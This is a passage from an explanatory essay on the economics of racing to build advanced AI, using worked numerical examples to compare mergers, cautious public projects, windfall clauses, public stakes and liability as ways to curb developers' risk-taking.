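*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason to agree early. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once AI is more capable than safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the firms are level, they both pause if AI is only a little ahead of safety research, but race if it is far ahead. This is probably because a pause long enough for safety research to catch up would cost too much, while each further step in development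 adds less risk than the last. Faster safety research doesn't rule out racing. Firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes research on such races, reports that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain.

### Fewer competitors

Mergers would make some of these agreements unnecessary. In the example with two developers who would each lose 100 from ruin, each leads for any prize above 1.1. If they merge, the new company has no rival and counts both losses, so it deploys only for a prize above 23.3. It still doesn't count bystanders' losses, which would raise the minimum prize to about 1,100.

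Having fewer firms can also make other policies safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe only below the critical number of firms, so giving computing power to every firm in a crowded industry could increase that risk. Dziuda suggests in the UChicago Harris article that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support the rest, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. But the critical number depends on how firms value success and catastrophe, so a government can't choose a policy just by counting firms.

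A single developer would also have enormous power. Suppose merging all developers into one company cut the risk of a fatal accident from 10% to 5%, but created a 5% chance that the company's leaders would use AGI to take permanent control of everyone else. If the two disasters were equally bad, the merger would not reduce the expected harm. A monopoly could also charge more for its products. That would increase its share of the gain, and so the risk it was willing to take.

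An agreement between separate companies may be safer than a merger even if nobody wants power. In the example of developers who honestly misjudge a harmful system, one developer alone had a 16% chance of releasing it, while five who needed a majority to release it had about a 3% chance. A merger replaces five judgements with one, unless the new company keeps independent teams that can overrule its leaders.

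### A cautious public project

A government could also build AGI itself, or pay for a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can help in some circumstances. It offers a safer route to AGI and may encourage private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

Adding a much safer competitor could slow a race, even though more firms usually make it worse. With Tan's numbers, a developer whose system has a 90% chance of being safe leads for any prize above 1.1 if its rival is equally dangerous. If the rival is a public project with a 99% chance of being safe, the developer's average loss from following falls from 10 to 1, so it leads only for a prize above 11.1. The public project doesn't have to win to have this effect, but developers have to believe that it is much safer than they are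 and that it might succeed.

Overconfident developers probably won't believe that. A public project can also become less cautious, as the Manhattan Project did when its leaders put speed ahead of warnings about fallout. If other governments thought the project was really meant to give one country control of AGI, they might start their own, turning the race between companies into a race between states.

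Public ownership doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power either. A government already controls an army and a police force, so its leaders could do more with AGI than a company's could. Courts, elections and a free press may restrain them, but secrecy weakens all three. If several countries owned and inspected the project, each would have a way to stop the others from misusing it, but the project would be slower to start and harder to keep secure.

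### Sharing the gains

The remaining approach makes winning less valuable to the winner. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A public wealth fund collects and invests money for the public, and a government can also own shares in a developer directly.

The formula for the private risk threshold shows why sharing gains might help. Suppose the total gain is 100 and the harm is 1,000. A developer that receives 10% of the gain and bears 1% of the harm accepts any risk up to 50%. If it gives away nine-tenths of its share, it keeps 1% of the total gain, and its threshold falls to 9.1%, the same as society's.

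But suppose the developer alone has to pay a development cost of 5. It can gain at most 1, so it never builds anything, even though society should accept a risk of up to 8.6%. Letting it recover its costs from a successful project before sharing the rest would raise its threshold from zero to about 6%. It would still be slightly too cautious, because it would lose the 5 if the project failed. The best solution is to share the cost in the same proportion as the gain. If the public pays 99% of the cost and receives 99% of the gain, the developer's threshold is exactly 8.6%. A public fund that buys shares before development starts does roughly this, whereas a windfall clause gives the public part of the gain without having it pay any of the development cost.

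The calculation also assumes that the developer bears 1% of the harm. If a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 of harm and the firm could lose only 8, its share of the gain would have to be below a thousandth of 1% to match its share of the harm. Money would then hardly influence the decision, but people might still build the system for prestige or excitement, as some scientists did in the Manhattan Project.

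Who receives the money also affects the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models firms that sacrifice safety for speed, and they do this less if they don't much mind a rival winning. Suppose a careful firm has a 20% chance of winning, and the outcome has a 90% chance of being safe, whoever wins. Cutting corners would raise the firm's chance of winning to 30% but lower the chance of a safe outcome to 70%. A safe win is worth 1 to the firm and a disaster 0. If a rival's safe win is also worth 0, the firm can expect 0.18 by being careful and 0.21 by cutting corners. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.5, because the winner shares its prize, those figures become 0.54 and about 0.46.

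Giving half the prize to charity would not have the same effect on firms that cared only about their own money. Their expected payoffs would fall to 0.09 for being careful and 0.105 for cutting corners, so cutting corners would still be more profitable. A windfall clause can therefore slow a race more if it pays rivals as well as the public, although voters may find that hard to accept.

OpenAI used to cap its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about 26%.

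Whether the cap or the stake gives the nonprofit more depends on how much the company earns. Suppose investors put in 10 and their returns are capped at 100 times that, or 1,000. If the company earns 500, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap but 130 from a 26% stake. If it earns 10,000, the nonprofit gets 9,000 under the cap but 2,600 from the stake.

A cap also discourages the most extreme gambles. Suppose these investors could choose between a safe system certain to earn 1,000 and a dangerous one with a 70% chance of earning 10,000. With the cap, they would receive 1,000 from the safe system and an average of 700 from the dangerous one, so they would prefer the safe one. With 74% of the shares, they would receive 740 from the safe system and an average of 5,180 from the dangerous one. The change gave the nonprofit a more dependable income, but it restored the investors' incentive to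 pursue enormous, risky gains.

Some proposals would collect money whether or not AI makes huge profits. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers, with revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres. If the levy were a fixed amount, it would act like a higher development cost. For the developer with 10% of the gain and a cost of 5, an extra cost of 1 would lower the threshold from 25% to 20%. The levy would help displaced workers sooner than a windfall clause, but it would apply equally to safe and dangerous projects.

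A public stake can make officials want the race too. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people expects 4% of both the gain and the harm, so its threshold is 9.1%, the same as humanity's. If its government then buys shares in the company that raise the country's part of the gain to 30%, its threshold rises to 43%. Officials who regulate the company would also be deciding how much money goes into their own budget. A fund that paid everyone in the world equally would avoid this problem, but no government has an obvious reason to set one up alone.

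Sharing the gains strengthens a developer's claim to offer people a fair share of the benefit, which Hansson's test requires. But it doesn't replace consent, because a promised dividend doesn't give anyone a chance to refuse the risk.

### Which harms each arrangement reaches

How useful an arrangement is depends mainly on whether the developer could pay for the harm and whether anyone would be left afterwards.

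| Arrangement | Small harm that the developer can pay for | Large harm that it can't pay for | Final harm, such as extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability and insurance | Works well if victims can prove who caused the harm | Works only up to the developer's assets and insurance | Works only if the developer pays beforehand |
| Approval before release | Often costs more than it saves | Works if tests can reveal the danger safely | Works only if the regulator is right the first time |
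| Agreements between rivals | Seldom necessary | Help if rivals can check on each other | Help most before the race reaches its final stage |
| Fewer competitors | Can raise prices for little benefit | Reduce haste but leave out harm to bystanders | Reduce haste but concentrate power |
| Cautious public project | Seldom necessary | Helps if private developers trust it | Helps, but may start a race between states |
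| Shared gains | Can make developers too timid | Reduce the reward for gambling | Reduce the reward but compensate nobody |

Liability is usually enough for small harms. Requiring approval for every new chatbot would delay many useful products to prevent losses that a court could order the developer to compensate. Approval becomes more important when a developer can't pay for the harm, and sharing the gains can support approval by giving the developer less reason to hide a bad result. Liability remains useful for smaller accidents by the same developer.

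Regulators have the least room for error when a harm is irreversible. A regulator that approves a faulty car can order a recall, and other regulators can learn from the mistake, but nobody could correct an approval that led to extinction. Approval would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release, and an international agreement would have to cover developers that no single regulator can reach.
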